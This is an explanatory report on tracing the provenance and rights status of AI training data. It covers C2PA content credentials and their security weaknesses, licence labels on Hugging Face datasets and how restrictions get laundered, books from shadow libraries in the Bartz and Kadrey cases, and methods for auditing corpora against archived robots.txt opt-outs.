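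The name on the certificate often identifies a tool rather than a person. OpenAI, Adobe and Canva had signed 11 of the 15 manifests that IPTC found on news sites in July 2026. A signature from OpenAI is useful evidence that its software made the image, but a signature from Adobe shows only that its software handled a picture, not who took it.

### How many images carry these marks

IPTC's monthly Metawatch survey, which also supplied the robots.txt figures for news publishers, checks the images on publishers' sites for manifests and other metadata.

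| Mark | What IPTC counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA manifest, July 2026 | 15 of 6,845 images | 0.22% |
| C2PA manifest, November 2026 | About 40 of 7,350 images | 0.54% |
| Data Mining field, July 2026 | 46 of 6,766 images | 0.7% |
| Data Mining field | 14 of 547 publishers | 2.6% |
| Signed training-and-mining assertion | 1 of 502 publishers | 0.2% |

In July, 13 of the 15 manifests were valid. According to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, someone had altered one of the remaining two images after signing, and the other had an expired certificate. Four of the 15 images came from IPTC's own site. By November, the share of images with a manifest had more than doubled but was still tiny, according to IPTC's *Metawatch*. All four signed images from IPTC itself failed validation in that run, but the results do not include a reason.

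Signed permissions are rarer still. IPTC's *CAWG Training and Data Mining Assertion* lists only one publisher, which is again IPTC. That count includes both permissions and refusals, and a Data Mining field can also allow training. By comparison, about half of the surveyed publishers block at least one tracked crawler in robots.txt.

Six of the 14 publishers in IPTC's count had the Data Mining field on only one sampled image. This suggests that the field came with an agency's image and does not reflect the publisher's own policy. An auditor who finds the field in one image should therefore not assume that the publisher has reserved its rights in the rest.

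The survey probably overstates how often news images carry metadata, because it examines only the main image from each of up to 20 recent articles per site. IPTC considers main images the most likely to have come from an agency with their credit intact. In September 2026, 89.3% of the images surveyed had no embedded metadata. The survey covers only news publishers, so rates could be quite different on stock-photo sites or personal portfolios.

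When a downloaded image has no metadata, it is also hard to tell whether the publisher never embedded any or some software removed it. Part of the loss seems to occur in delivery networks, which often resize images for readers. IPTC's *CDN analysis* found IPTC metadata in 4.8% of images delivered by Fastly and 7.4% of those delivered by Cloudflare, compared with 12.8% of images with no identified network. The networks serve different publishers, so the comparison does not isolate the networks' effect. Most images with no identified network also lacked metadata, so delivery networks can't be the only reason it is missing.

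The date of the crawl matters here too, because a publisher's practice can change quickly. None of the Chicago Tribune's sampled images had IPTC metadata in June, July or August 2026, but 47% did in September, when data-mining preferences also appeared.

### How manifests get lost, and how to recover them

The hash in a manifest is computed from the file's bytes, so it no longer matches if a website shrinks a photograph or converts it to another format, even if the picture looks the same. Some software removes the manifest altogether. Cloudflare writes that delivery networks frequently stripped credentials when they transformed images. It now has a setting that keeps the credentials and adds Cloudflare's own signature for the change, and Fastly offers a similar feature. A developer who resizes images for training can cause the same loss, even if the originals arrived intact.

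When a file's hash doesn't match the one in its manifest, the auditor can still read the signer's name and any permission in the manifest, but has to confirm that the manifest belongs to this picture, because someone could have copied it from another file. In the altered image from July, the signature on the manifest was correct but the file's bytes had changed. IPTC attributes such cases mainly to delivery networks that re-encode images.

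If the manifest is gone, an auditor can sometimes recover it through a watermark. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and allied agencies describe this approach, called Durable Content Credentials. The signer keeps a copy of the manifest in a repository and embeds an identifying code in the pixels as an invisible watermark. The auditor's software reads the code, fetches the stored manifest and checks its signature. The original hash still won't match the resized picture, so the link between the manifest and the picture depends on the watermark.

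An auditor can also use a fingerprint, a short summary of how a picture looks. Unlike an ordinary hash, it stays similar when someone resizes or compresses the picture. Nobody has to embed it beforehand, because the auditor computes it from the picture and then searches a database of fingerprints from signed images. C2PA calls fingerprints and watermarks "soft bindings" and suggests using them with manifest repositories when someone has removed a manifest.

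Young and colleagues think a watermark that leads to a manifest signed in a secure environment can support a high-confidence result. They consider fingerprints too unreliable for that and expensive to match at scale, but still recommend them for manual investigation of important cases. An auditor could use fingerprints to examine a few hundred disputed photographs, but probably not to search a corpus of a billion images.

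Both routes work only if the signer has prepared for them. The auditor also needs access to the repository and, for watermarks, to a decoder. Young and colleagues advise against opening decoders to the public without additional safeguards, since attackers could use their output to learn how to defeat the watermark. An auditor may therefore need an agreement with each company. How to run the repositories is not yet established, and the researchers leave open whether they should be centralised.

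### What the 2026 security analyses found

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, tested whether C2PA meets its own security goals. These are that a validator will detect tampering with a manifest and changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers. The researchers examined version 2.2 of the specification, several validators and C2PA's programme for certifying products, and concluded that C2PA achieves neither goal.

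The most serious problem is stolen or misused keys. A certificate authority can revoke a certificate when someone has misused its key, but the specification did not require validators to check for revocation. In one case, a photographer used a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. More than six months later, one of Adobe's validators still reported the signature as valid. Another validator reported it as invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. An auditor should check for revocation separately and run more than one validator.

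The time stamp is also a weak point. It protects the signature, but the signed data does not refer to it, so an attacker can replace the stamp without detection. An honest time-stamp authority records when it received the data, so a replacement would normally make a manifest look newer than it is. A photographer's refusal could then seem to postdate the crawl, and a refusal may count only if it existed before the developer copied the file. Auditors should look for earlier copies of the file before they rely on its date.

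Golaszewski and colleagues also changed the location data in a picture from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and a validator displayed the false location without a warning because the phone had left that data outside the hash. Expired certificates can also make a genuine manifest stop validating. An unaltered image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 but not a year later. A trusted time stamp is meant to prevent this by showing that the certificate was valid at signing, but time stamps are optional.

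Google, in its phone, and C2PA, in version 2.3 of its specification (January 2026), adopted some of the researchers' suggestions. Version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of the remaining concerns, according to Golaszewski and colleagues. C2PA's white paper distinguishes its specifications from the products that implement them. That distinction could explain some of the contradictory results between validators, but not the failure to check for revocation, because the specification itself permitted that.

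To study false statements under valid signatures, Nemecek and colleagues generated 500 images with an AI model, added an invisible watermark that marked them as synthetic, and signed them with manifests that described a human edit and omitted the digital source type. The signatures and watermarks each passed verification, even though the manifests hid the images' AI origin. A check that compared the two signals classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including 1,500 that the researchers had compressed, cropped or otherwise degraded before signing.

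That perfect score came from one image generator and one known watermark, so it is weak evidence for a corpus with many unknown generators and watermarks. The researchers also signed with a certificate they had made themselves, which a validator using C2PA's trust list would not have trusted. Their false manifest, as printed, declares only an edit, but the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions* requires every manifest to begin with an action that creates or opens the file, so a stricter validator might have rejected it. Despite these limits, the weakness remains, because a manifest can be validly signed and still contain false statements. An auditor looking for AI-generated images should check for watermarks even where a manifest is valid.

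Young and colleagues reach a similar view, although Microsoft helped to found C2PA. They recommend combining signed manifests with watermarks and warn of "reversal" attacks, which make a real photograph look synthetic or a synthetic one look real. They consider high-confidence results impossible for pictures signed on an ordinary offline camera, because the owner may be able to tamper with the camera. They propose secure hardware, with certificates that show how well the device protects its key. C2PA introduced such security levels in version 2.3. But in August 2026, *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) presented an AI-generated image that validated as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app, which held the highest of these levels.

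### Three copies of one photograph

Suppose a photographer signs a picture in March 2026 with an assertion that disallows generative training. An auditor later finds three copies in an image generator's training corpus.

One copy of the photograph still has its original bytes and a valid manifest. Assuming nobody misused the signing key, the auditor can report who signed the refusal and that the part of the file covered by the hash has not changed since. The signature does not establish whether the signer held the rights, which is especially uncertain if the certificate names only a software company. A further assertion from the Creator Assertions Working Group lets a named person or organisation prove control of a digital identity, and would help here if the photographer had used it.

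Another copy, a smaller version from a newspaper's site, has no manifest. The missing manifest is not evidence that the photographer permitted training or that the picture is fake. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* warns that systems built on C2PA may nonetheless trust content less when it lacks this metadata. The auditor can match the smaller picture to the signed one by its appearance. The match establishes where the picture came from, but a court might still ask whether the developer could have known of the refusal when it had only the newspaper's version.

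The last copy has a valid manifest from an unfamiliar company, with generative training set to "allowed". The company may have bought the rights, or it may have removed the photographer's manifest and signed the file again. The signature would be valid either way. To find out which happened, the auditor would have to ask the company for its contract with the photographer.

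## Licence labels on datasets and the loss of origin in copies

Many developers build their corpora partly from datasets that other people have uploaded. The uploader usually chooses the licence label and may own none of the content. A wrong label on a dataset can cover millions of works, whereas re-signing a photograph changes the label on only one file.

### What dataset labels contain

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models and datasets, displays a licence tag for each dataset. It takes the tag from a short header in the dataset card, a text file in which the uploader describes the data. An invented header might read:

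```
license: mit
language: en
source_datasets: original
```

The MIT licence lets anyone reuse the material as long as they keep the licence text and copyright notice. The last line means the data do not come from another dataset. Both entries are the uploader's own statements. The rest of the card is ordinary prose and may describe how the uploader collected the data.

Croissant, a format that the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, describes datasets in a form that software can read. A Croissant file can give the dataset's creator and licence, the address and hash of each file, and the fields in each record. An auditor can use the hashes to check whether a developer's copy matches the published one. Hugging Face generates Croissant files from its own metadata, so a wrong licence in a dataset card also appears in the Croissant file.

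A bill of materials for AI lists a model's components, including its training datasets, with the origin and licence of each. Two standards, SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX, can describe the whole chain from dataset to model to application. But according to *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), no tool fills in these descriptions automatically, and only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets.

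### The Data Provenance Initiative's audit

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers and lawyers, carried out the first large check of these labels. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined 1,858 text datasets for fine-tuning from 44 widely used collections. They gathered every licence listed for each dataset on hosting sites and in papers, then looked for one that the creators had given to the data rather than to the accompanying code. They sorted the licences by whether they limited commercial use, required attribution or required derived data to carry the same terms. If a dataset had several licences, they used the strictest. They also recorded the creators and the original sources of the text.

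They classed 432 datasets as restricted to non-commercial or academic use. The last column below, calculated from their counts, shows how many of these each site listed as commercially usable.

| Site | Datasets with no licence listed | Restricted datasets listed as commercially usable |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 58 of 432 (13%) |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 122 of 432 (28%) |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 7 of 432 (2%) |

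In the audit's headline figures, the three sites' labels were too permissive in 29%, 27% and 16% of cases. These figures overstate how often a site displayed a false permission, because they include restricted datasets for which the site listed no licence. The researchers think many errors arose because contributors mistook a licence on code for a licence on data. They could not find a licence for 31% of the datasets.

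The restricted group also includes datasets generated with OpenAI's models. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using the output to develop competing models, but the terms are a contract and may not bind someone who downloads the dataset from a third party.

### Later audits

Licence labels do not seem to have become more common since the 2023 audit. *Don't Trust the Label* cites a 2025 study in which 74.7% of all Hugging Face datasets had no recognisable licence tag, though the 2023 audit covered only popular datasets. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025) reports similar problems in specialist data, with licences missing in 16% of cases and other datasets whose website, design document and paper gave conflicting licences.

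The Data Provenance Initiative extended its audit to nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets and compared their licences with the terms of their sources. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found that only 21% of the text, measured in tokens, had a non-commercial dataset licence, but 99.8% had at least one source with a non-commercial restriction. Many of the restricted sources were AI models with terms like OpenAI's. The text datasets were for fine-tuning, so these figures do not cover the web pages used in pretraining.

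Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, automated the tracing. Their software finds the sources and tools behind a dataset, then the sources behind those, and so on. In the deepest case it followed 16 steps. It gives each component a score from 1 (most risky) to 5 (least risky) on criteria such as permission to modify the data, and combines the scores as follows:

aggregate score = Σ (weight of criterion × lowest score of any component on that criterion)

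A single bad source can therefore lower the score of everything built on it. Of 2,852 datasets whose own licences seemed to allow commercial use, only 605 (21%) still did after tracing under this cautious standard. UltraFeedback, which has an MIT label, fell into the riskiest class because its chain included Common Crawl and GPT-4. The result shows how often labels omit known risks, but it does not show that the other 79% are infringements.

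The software may still be useful for a first pass. On 216 test datasets, its lists of sources overlapped 81% with a reference list that legal experts had agreed on, versus 64% for lawyers working individually. It cost about $0.29 per dataset, compared with $207 for the lawyers.

Restrictions also tend to disappear when developers release models. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* that only 3.9% of share-alike datasets and 20.7% of non-commercial ones led to a model with the same type of licence. An auditor therefore can't infer the data's licences from the model's. A different licence is not necessarily a breach, because it is unsettled whether a model counts as an adaptation of its training data.

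A few datasets cause most of the uncertainty. In *Don't Trust the Label*, a tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which an unlicensed dataset fed into a model with a declared licence. ImageNet-1K, a standard image collection with no declared licence, fed into 208 such models. Tracing the rights in a few dozen popular datasets would help with many audits.

Even a correct permissive tag is often hard to verify. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of 1,015 datasets with common permissive labels, 96.5% lacked the full licence text and only 2.3% had both the text and a copyright notice. Without a notice, an auditor may not know who granted the permission or whether they had the right to grant it.

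### How a restricted work gets a permissive label

Suppose a university releases a set of exam questions for non-commercial use. A programmer converts them to another format, publishes the conversion script under the MIT licence, and uploads the questions to Hugging Face with the tag `mit`. Someone else merges this copy with 50 other datasets and labels the collection Apache-2.0, which, like MIT, allows commercial use. A developer who filters by tag then accepts the questions as free to use. The questions can end up mislabelled this way without anyone lying, but only the university could have permitted commercial use.

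This is often called licence laundering. *The Common Pile v0.1* tries to avoid it by including only sources whose licences could confidently be traced to the copyright holder. It therefore leaves out OpenAlex, YouTube Commons and a Hacker News dataset from Kaggle. For web pages, the team searched 52 Common Crawl releases for Creative Commons markers. A marker might apply only to one photograph on a page, so they checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept those where everything had an open licence. They also selected more than 2,000 YouTube channels that publish original material under CC BY.

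Large web corpora such as FineWeb and Dolma use the ODC-By licence, which covers the compilation but not the documents in it. The label is correct, but a developer could misread it as permission to use every page.

The builders acknowledge that these checks cannot catch everything. For example, a public-domain government report may quote a copyrighted book, and an owner may change a licence after the collection date. Longpre and colleagues also point out that YouTube's terms prohibit outsiders from crawling the site, even when a video's creator has chosen an open licence. An auditor could therefore class the transcript of such a video as openly licensed by its author and still report a possible breach of the platform's terms.

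### Books from shadow libraries

Shadow libraries distribute books without the rights holders' permission. The Books3 dataset contained 196,640 books from one of them, Bibliotik, and circulated with an MIT licence label. Website opt-outs are of little use because a book file has no robots.txt and often did not come from the publisher's site. The copyright page inside the book may survive the copying, but a developer's cleaning software can remove it.

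In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, the judge found that an Anthropic co-founder had downloaded Books3 in early 2021 and at least five million copies of books from Library Genesis (LibGen) that June. In July 2022, Anthropic downloaded at least two million copies from the Pirate Library Mirror. It also bought used printed books in bulk and scanned them. Anthropic chose training texts from the resulting central library, according to *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb.

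Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic's training on the books and its scanning of purchased copies were fair use, the US exception for certain unlicensed uses, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. He did not decide whether downloading a pirated book solely for training could be fair use (Sookman, 2025, *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use*). Anthropic settled the case for $1.5 billion. The court approved the settlement in July 2026, at about $3,000 per book for more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers had claimed 91% of them (AP, 2026). A book's presence on the settlement list is good evidence that Anthropic downloaded it, but does not show that a particular Claude model trained on it.

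*Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same week, involved similar facts, but the ruling had a different emphasis. Meta had downloaded books from shadow libraries, including LibGen, to train its Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria found for Meta on fair use, mainly because the authors who sued had not produced enough evidence of harm to the market for their books. They also accused Meta of stripping copyright notices from the books before training. Chhabria rejected that claim too, because he had found the training itself to be fair use.

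The developer gains most from the missing record of origin, because it avoids paying to buy or license the books. Later users of a dataset such as Books3 can also say that they relied on its licence label.

An auditor with the corpus can often identify a book from its text, but not how the developer got it. A scan of a purchased novel and a LibGen copy of the same novel may look almost the same after cleaning. An acquisition log would show how the developer got the book if it recorded the source, date and hash of each original file and linked that file to the training copy. The original file names can also help. According to the *Order on Fair Use* in the Bartz case, most file names in Books3 identified the book. If a developer kept only the cleaned text, this evidence would be gone.

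### Data from suppliers

A developer may also buy text or images from a company that crawled, licensed or bought them. A contract then states the terms of use instead of a public label. The supplier may deliver the text without web addresses, so the auditor can't look up the opt-outs that applied.

Both the supplier and the developer can benefit from this. A supplier that hides its sources makes it harder for customers to go directly to those sources. The developer can point to the supplier's assurance that it had the necessary rights, and may never ask for proof. The audits above cover public datasets, so they do not show how often such assurances are wrong. But public documentation gives some idea of how hard it is to trace sources and their licences. Kim and colleagues needed a separate category for descriptions as vague as "a collection of books gathered from websites", and they found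 licence terms for only 8,072 of the 17,429 datasets, tools and other sources they traced.

An auditor could trace the items to their origins again only if the supplier delivered a list of each item's original address, collection date, hash and licence. The auditor would also need the supplier's own contracts, because a supplier can pass on only the rights it has. If those contracts are confidential, the supplier could show them to the auditor alone.

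### Paraphrased and synthetic text

Text written by AI models is a growing part of fine-tuning data. In the public datasets that Longpre and colleagues examined, it grew from less than 0.1% of the volume of encyclopedia text in 2020 to about 10% in 2024. Models produce some of it by paraphrasing existing documents or turning them into questions and answers.

Paraphrasing defeats most provenance signals. The new text lacks the original's copyright notice and web address, its hash is different, and a search for the original sentences finds nothing. If someone uploads the output under an open licence, the terms of the model that generated it can be lost too. The developer gains usable training material that is hard to trace and avoids any duty to credit the author. *The Common Pile* excludes text written by language models because it is unsettled whether anyone can openly license the output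 of a model trained on unlicensed work.

Text with no recorded source does not always infringe copyright. Copyright protects an author's expression rather than the facts, so a paraphrase that takes only the facts may be lawful. But it can still spoil a benchmark if it rewords a test question, or be dangerous if it rewords a pathogen protocol.

Developers have to record the origin of synthetic text when they generate it. For each document, they would need to store an identifier for the source document, the name and version of the model, the instruction it received, and the date. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proposes listing data sources and licences in a manifest and publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of it, called a commitment, which would expose later changes. The commitment would not reveal that a licence in the list was wrong from the start.

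### One article with four labels

Suppose a magazine publishes an article about sleep research in March 2026. Its robots.txt admits CCBot but contains a Content Signals line that refuses AI training. The article then reaches one developer's corpus by four routes:

| Route | Label on the copy | What the auditor can still use |
|---|---|---|
| A web corpus made from Common Crawl | ODC-By, for the collection | The article's address, which leads to the archived refusal |
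| A scanned issue from a shadow library, uploaded as a dataset | MIT | The magazine's name in a footer, if cleaning left it in |
| A purchased news archive | "Licensed news content" | The supplier's contract |
| Questions and answers that a model wrote from the article | Apache-2.0 | The article's facts in different words |

The developer's deduplication software flags the first three as near-copies and keeps the longest, which came from the shadow library. The corpus now lists the article once, with an MIT label. An auditor who sorted the corpus by label would count the article as freely usable. An auditor who searched for its wording would find it, but might not learn about the refusal or the supplier's contract.

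If a deduplication log listed all three copies, the auditor could trace the web copy to the magazine's refusal, then check whether the supplier's contract permitted training despite it. If the contract did, the developer would have had permission to train on the article, but might still have to answer for downloading the pirated issue. Without the log, the developer could say that the surviving copy came from the supplier, and the auditor would have to look for scanning errors to show otherwise.

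The questions and answers would remain as a separate document, because their wording is too different for the software to match them to the article. If the magazine complained and the developer deleted the article, the questions and answers would stay in the corpus unless someone had recorded which article they came from.

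## Checking a training corpus against the signals

An auditor who has the corpus can look for pages whose owners had opted out, even though the text itself rarely shows it. The auditor uses each document's address to look up the signal in an archive:

1. Recover the document's web address and the date on which a crawler copied it.
2. Find the site's robots.txt from around that date.
3. Apply its rules to the address, for each crawler that matters to the audit.
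4. Count the documents as allowed, refused or unknown.

This procedure finds owners' refusals. It does little for hazardous material, which rarely carries a mark of any kind.

### Finding the archived file

The first step is easy if the developer kept good records. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert et al., 2025) describes HPLT v2, a collection of web text in 193 languages. The HPLT software extracts each page's address, the time of the crawl and the position of the original record in the crawl archive. The position is especially useful because it lets an auditor find the server's full reply in the archive and read any opt-out in the headers. Common Crawl has experimented with counting such opt-outs in its own archive.

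For the second step, Common Crawl publishes the robots.txt files that CCBot fetches. *Data Sets Containing Robots.txt Files and Non-200 Responses* (Nagel, 2016) announced the series, which began with the August 2016 crawl. PADAS Lab's *Different annual statistics of the Common Crawl robots.txt web archives* reports that the last set of 2023 contained 74.3 million responses, 56% of them valid robots.txt files. The rest include error messages, which the auditor should keep because crawlers have to treat a missing file and a server failure differently.

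An audit of a few thousand sites doesn't need the whole set of robots.txt records. In *Downloading the robots.txt files for all .com and .co.uk domains*, a reply on Common Crawl's mailing list, Sebastian (2025) explains how to look up the relevant records in an index and download only those. For an audit of all .com sites, which supply about 45% of the records, he considers it simpler to download everything.

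For pages copied before August 2016, the auditor can use the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of websites. It is also the better source if the developer ran its own crawler, because Lawenda found that many sites that block CCBot are missing from Common Crawl's page records. But the Internet Archive may have no copy from the day of the crawl. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, in their study of news sites, used the latest copy made before each date they examined. An owner could have changed the file between that copy and the crawl, so an auditor should also check the next copy. If both contain the same rule, it very probably applied on the day of the crawl. If they differ, the auditor should class the document as unknown.

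Some sites' past robots.txt files are unavailable. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, used the Internet Archive to trace the robots.txt files of 20 large domains month by month from 2016 to 2025. They had to leave out The Guardian because they could not retrieve its files.

### Which date's signal counts

Take an article from the invented site news.example, which CCBot copied on 2 October 2023. The archive holds two versions of the site's robots.txt:

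| Date of the file | GPTBot | CCBot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2023 | Barred | Allowed |
| 1 June 2024 | Barred | Barred |

CCBot broke no rule when it copied the article. Because CCBot follows robots.txt, checking its rules on the crawl date should find almost no refusals in any corpus made from Common Crawl. The rule for GPTBot is more informative. If OpenAI trained on the article, the auditor can report that the site had already barred OpenAI's own crawler, although OpenAI may have obtained the article another way. If another company did, the site had not refused that company by name on the crawl date.

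The June 2024 file shows a broader refusal, but it came eight months after the crawl. Under the IETF's draft on attaching preferences to web content, only the file in force at the crawl would count. Copyright law may differ, because a developer who downloads the article from Common Crawl in July 2024 makes a new copy, and the site's refusal arguably applies to that copy. In Kneschke's case, the Hamburg court considered the technology available when LAION downloaded the photograph. An auditor should therefore also record when the developer obtained the data.

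Hutiri and colleagues point out that a refusal made after training has no effect on the finished model. The developer could still respect it when training its next model.

An auditor who checks only the current file can also miss an earlier refusal. If news.example dropped its rules in 2025, as some publishers did after signing licensing deals, the auditor would class the article as allowed.

Robots.txt files can change within a few weeks. Google announced Google-Extended at the end of September 2023, and Common Crawl found many mentions of it in the robots.txt files from the crawl made shortly afterwards. The files from the previous crawl could not have contained a rule for it.

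Burchell and colleagues started with 4.5 petabytes of web archives, mostly from 2012 to 2022, and took robots.txt files from the same archives, so the rules dated from the period of the crawls. They then removed pages whose rules excluded all crawlers, CCBot or the Internet Archive's crawler. This respects what owners had asked of those crawlers, but the rules are very little evidence of what owners wanted for AI training, because OpenAI did not announce GPTBot until August 2023.

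### Applying current rules to old pages

Fan and colleagues instead removed documents from the FineWeb-Edu dataset if the site's robots.txt, as of January 2025, barred any of 11 named crawlers, or all crawlers, from accessing them. This removed 8% of the tokens.

The 8% is not a count of violations, because some sites had changed their files after the crawl and others may already have barred GPTBot or another AI crawler but admitted CCBot, as news.example did in October 2023. An auditor would have to repeat the check with files from the crawl dates to separate the two groups. The figure also includes sites closed to every crawler, which Lawenda's survey left out.

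A later cut-off would probably remove more. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's figure for FineWeb-Edu is higher, at more than 20%, and uses rules from August 2025. But it covers only text collected before 2024, so the later rules may not explain the whole difference.

A group of Swiss research institutions applied the same method to the training data of Apertus, a family of open language models. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, describe the steps for Apertus 1.0:

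1. They ranked web domains by the amount of text each contributed to two large datasets made from Common Crawl, one English and one multilingual.
2. They selected the million largest English domains and the million largest non-English ones.
3. They fetched each domain's robots.txt in January 2025.
4. They removed the content that these files closed to AI crawlers from all crawls between 2013 and 2024.

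English data shrank by about 8%, from 4.9 to 4.5 trillion tokens, and multilingual data by about 4%, from 47 to 45 trillion. The English figure does not independently confirm Fan and colleagues' result, because the two teams overlap and used the same dataset, date and list of crawlers.

The Apertus developers kept a site's pages if the site had gone offline or its file was unavailable for another reason, and they did not check domains outside the two lists. An auditor who finds such a page in the corpus can say that the developers followed their stated policy, but should class the page as unknown. The owner of a site that closed in 2020, for example, never had the chance to refuse an AI crawler by name.

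The result also depends on which crawlers the auditor checks. Hernández-Cano and colleagues give a breakdown for 2.2 million removed English documents. That is far too few documents to account for 0.4 trillion tokens, so the breakdown probably describes a sample.

| Crawler barred by the site | Share of the removed English documents |
|---|---|
| GPTBot | 82% |
| CCBot | 64% |
| ClaudeBot | 44% |
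| Meta-ExternalAgent | 18% |

An auditor who searched only for rules against Meta's crawler would thus have found less than a fifth of these documents.

An auditor could not tell from test scores whether a developer had removed the refused pages. Fan and colleagues trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one with the refused pages and one without. The model trained with them averaged 42.5% on ten general tests, and the other averaged 42.8%. Only medical material made a consistent difference. When the researchers added refused medical pages late in a longer training run, the score on a test of biomedical questions rose from 61.4% to 63.0%. Larger models might show bigger gaps, because they retain more of their training data.

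These results also weaken a possible defence for developers who ignore opt-outs. Respecting opt-outs reduced general ability very little, at least at this scale and at the opt-out rates of January 2025.

### Copies on other sites

Searching a corpus by URL finds a newspaper's own pages but misses copies of its articles on other sites. Fan and colleagues checked how many copies remained after their filtering by looking for documents that shared a 50-word sequence with pages from three sites that restrict crawlers.

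| Site | Documents with a match before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| nytimes.com | 0.354% | 0.267% |
| medicalxpress.com | 0.702% | 0.637% |
| stackexchange.com | 0.539% | 0.348% |

Filtering removed only about a quarter of the documents that matched the New York Times. The researchers inspected some of the rest and found many republished articles, including one on a personal blog that did not block crawlers.

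A match does not always mean that someone copied from the restricted site. The health news site Medical Xpress had republished an Associated Press report that also appeared on another news site. One match with Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, was a passage from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which is in the public domain and also appears on Wikiquote. An auditor can use shared wording to find possible copying but has to check who published the text first and whether the other site had permission.

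Fan and colleagues then removed all pages from 1,158 news publishers, whether or not the publishers had opted out. The corpus lost a further 4% of its tokens, but the model did no worse on questions about recent and political facts. The researchers attribute this to republished copies of articles and to other sources that report the same facts.

They still consider filtering by address the most practical method, which seems right for a whole corpus. But a newspaper that wants to know whether its articles are in the corpus also needs to search the text.

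### Why an image's address is not enough

Many image datasets contain no images. They list the address of each image with a caption, and the developer downloads the files. A photographer's portfolio might use these two addresses:

```
Page:   https://photographer.example/portfolio/
Image:  https://cdn.host.example/8f3a.jpg
```

A photographer may display an image on their own site but serve the file from a delivery network that also serves thousands of unrelated customers. The photographer can put an opt-out in the site's robots.txt, in a tag on the page or in the site's terms of use. Dataset-building software finds the image's address in the page's HTML, copies it with the alternative text as a caption, and often discards the page's address. An auditor who later looks up the image's address finds the delivery network's robots.txt and terms, which may not reflect the photographer's wishes.

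The auditor can still download the image file and read its metadata, content credentials and any X-Robots-Tag in the server's response. To recover the page-level signals, the auditor would have to search a web archive for pages that embed the image. Several sites may have used the same image, and without the page's address, the auditor can't tell from the dataset which site supplied it.

The developers of Apertus ran into this problem when they added images and audio to the models. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, October 2026), the report on Apertus 1.5, describes two ways to filter MINT-1T, a large dataset of web pages with images. The web-page part of MINT-1T keeps each page's address, so the developers could compare it with the robots.txt files they had collected for web text. Keeping only domains in that collection would have discarded about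 96% of the dataset. They instead removed only known opt-outs, about 2%.

The large gap comes from domains whose robots.txt nobody had checked. From these two figures alone, the true share of opt-outs could be anywhere from about 2% to 96%. It is probably much closer to 2%, since most websites carry no opt-out, but an auditor should not report 2% as the total. They could narrow the range by fetching archived robots.txt files for a random sample of the unchecked domains.

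Xu and colleagues recorded opt-out filtering by domain as "not technically available" for datasets with only an image host's address or the name of an earlier dataset. Recording this is better than reporting zero opt-outs, because the auditor then knows that nobody could check.

### An audit of DataComp's images

In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) looked for several kinds of marks in CommonPool, the 12.8 billion image-text pairs collected for the DataComp project. They used only the samples with English captions from two smaller versions. The smaller of the two listed 6.3 million such samples, but the researchers could download only 4.8 million of the images. An auditor who has only the list therefore can't inspect the other 24%, although a developer who downloaded those images earlier may still have them.

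The researchers searched for copyright claims in the caption, any text visible in the image, and the copyright field of the EXIF metadata, a standard set of fields in image files.

| Place | Images with a copyright claim | Share of the 4.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Caption | 10,585 | 0.22% |
| Text visible in the image | 4,307 | 0.09% |
| EXIF copyright field | 108,951 | 2.27% |
| At least one of these | 123,096 | 2.56% |

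The three searches found almost entirely different images. At most 747 images turned up in more than one search, because the three totals add up to only 747 more than the number of images with at least one claim. An auditor who read only captions would have found less than a tenth of the images with a claim. A sample ten times as large had nearly the same rates, from which the researchers estimate that the full dataset contains about 122 million images with a claim.

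A copyright claim is weaker evidence than an opt-out because it does not mention AI training. It does show that someone asserted ownership, which makes it harder for a developer to plead ignorance. The researchers' search terms for captions and visible text also included Creative Commons licences, so some of the images may have been free to reuse.

Visible watermarks, such as an agency's name across a picture, were more common. The researchers examined 955 random images by hand and found watermarks on 106, or 11.1%. Allowing for sampling error, they estimate that 9% to 13% of the dataset's images have one.

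Nobody can examine billions of images by hand, and the automatic detectors performed poorly. On a standard test set, one detector had found 96% of the watermarks, and 97% of the images it flagged had one. On the 955 CommonPool images, these figures fell to 52% and 43%. Some of the increase in false alarms was expected, because half of the test images had watermarks, compared with a ninth of the CommonPool images. That difference does not explain why the detector also missed many more watermarks. The researchers found that detectors often mistook ordinary text in a picture for a watermark.

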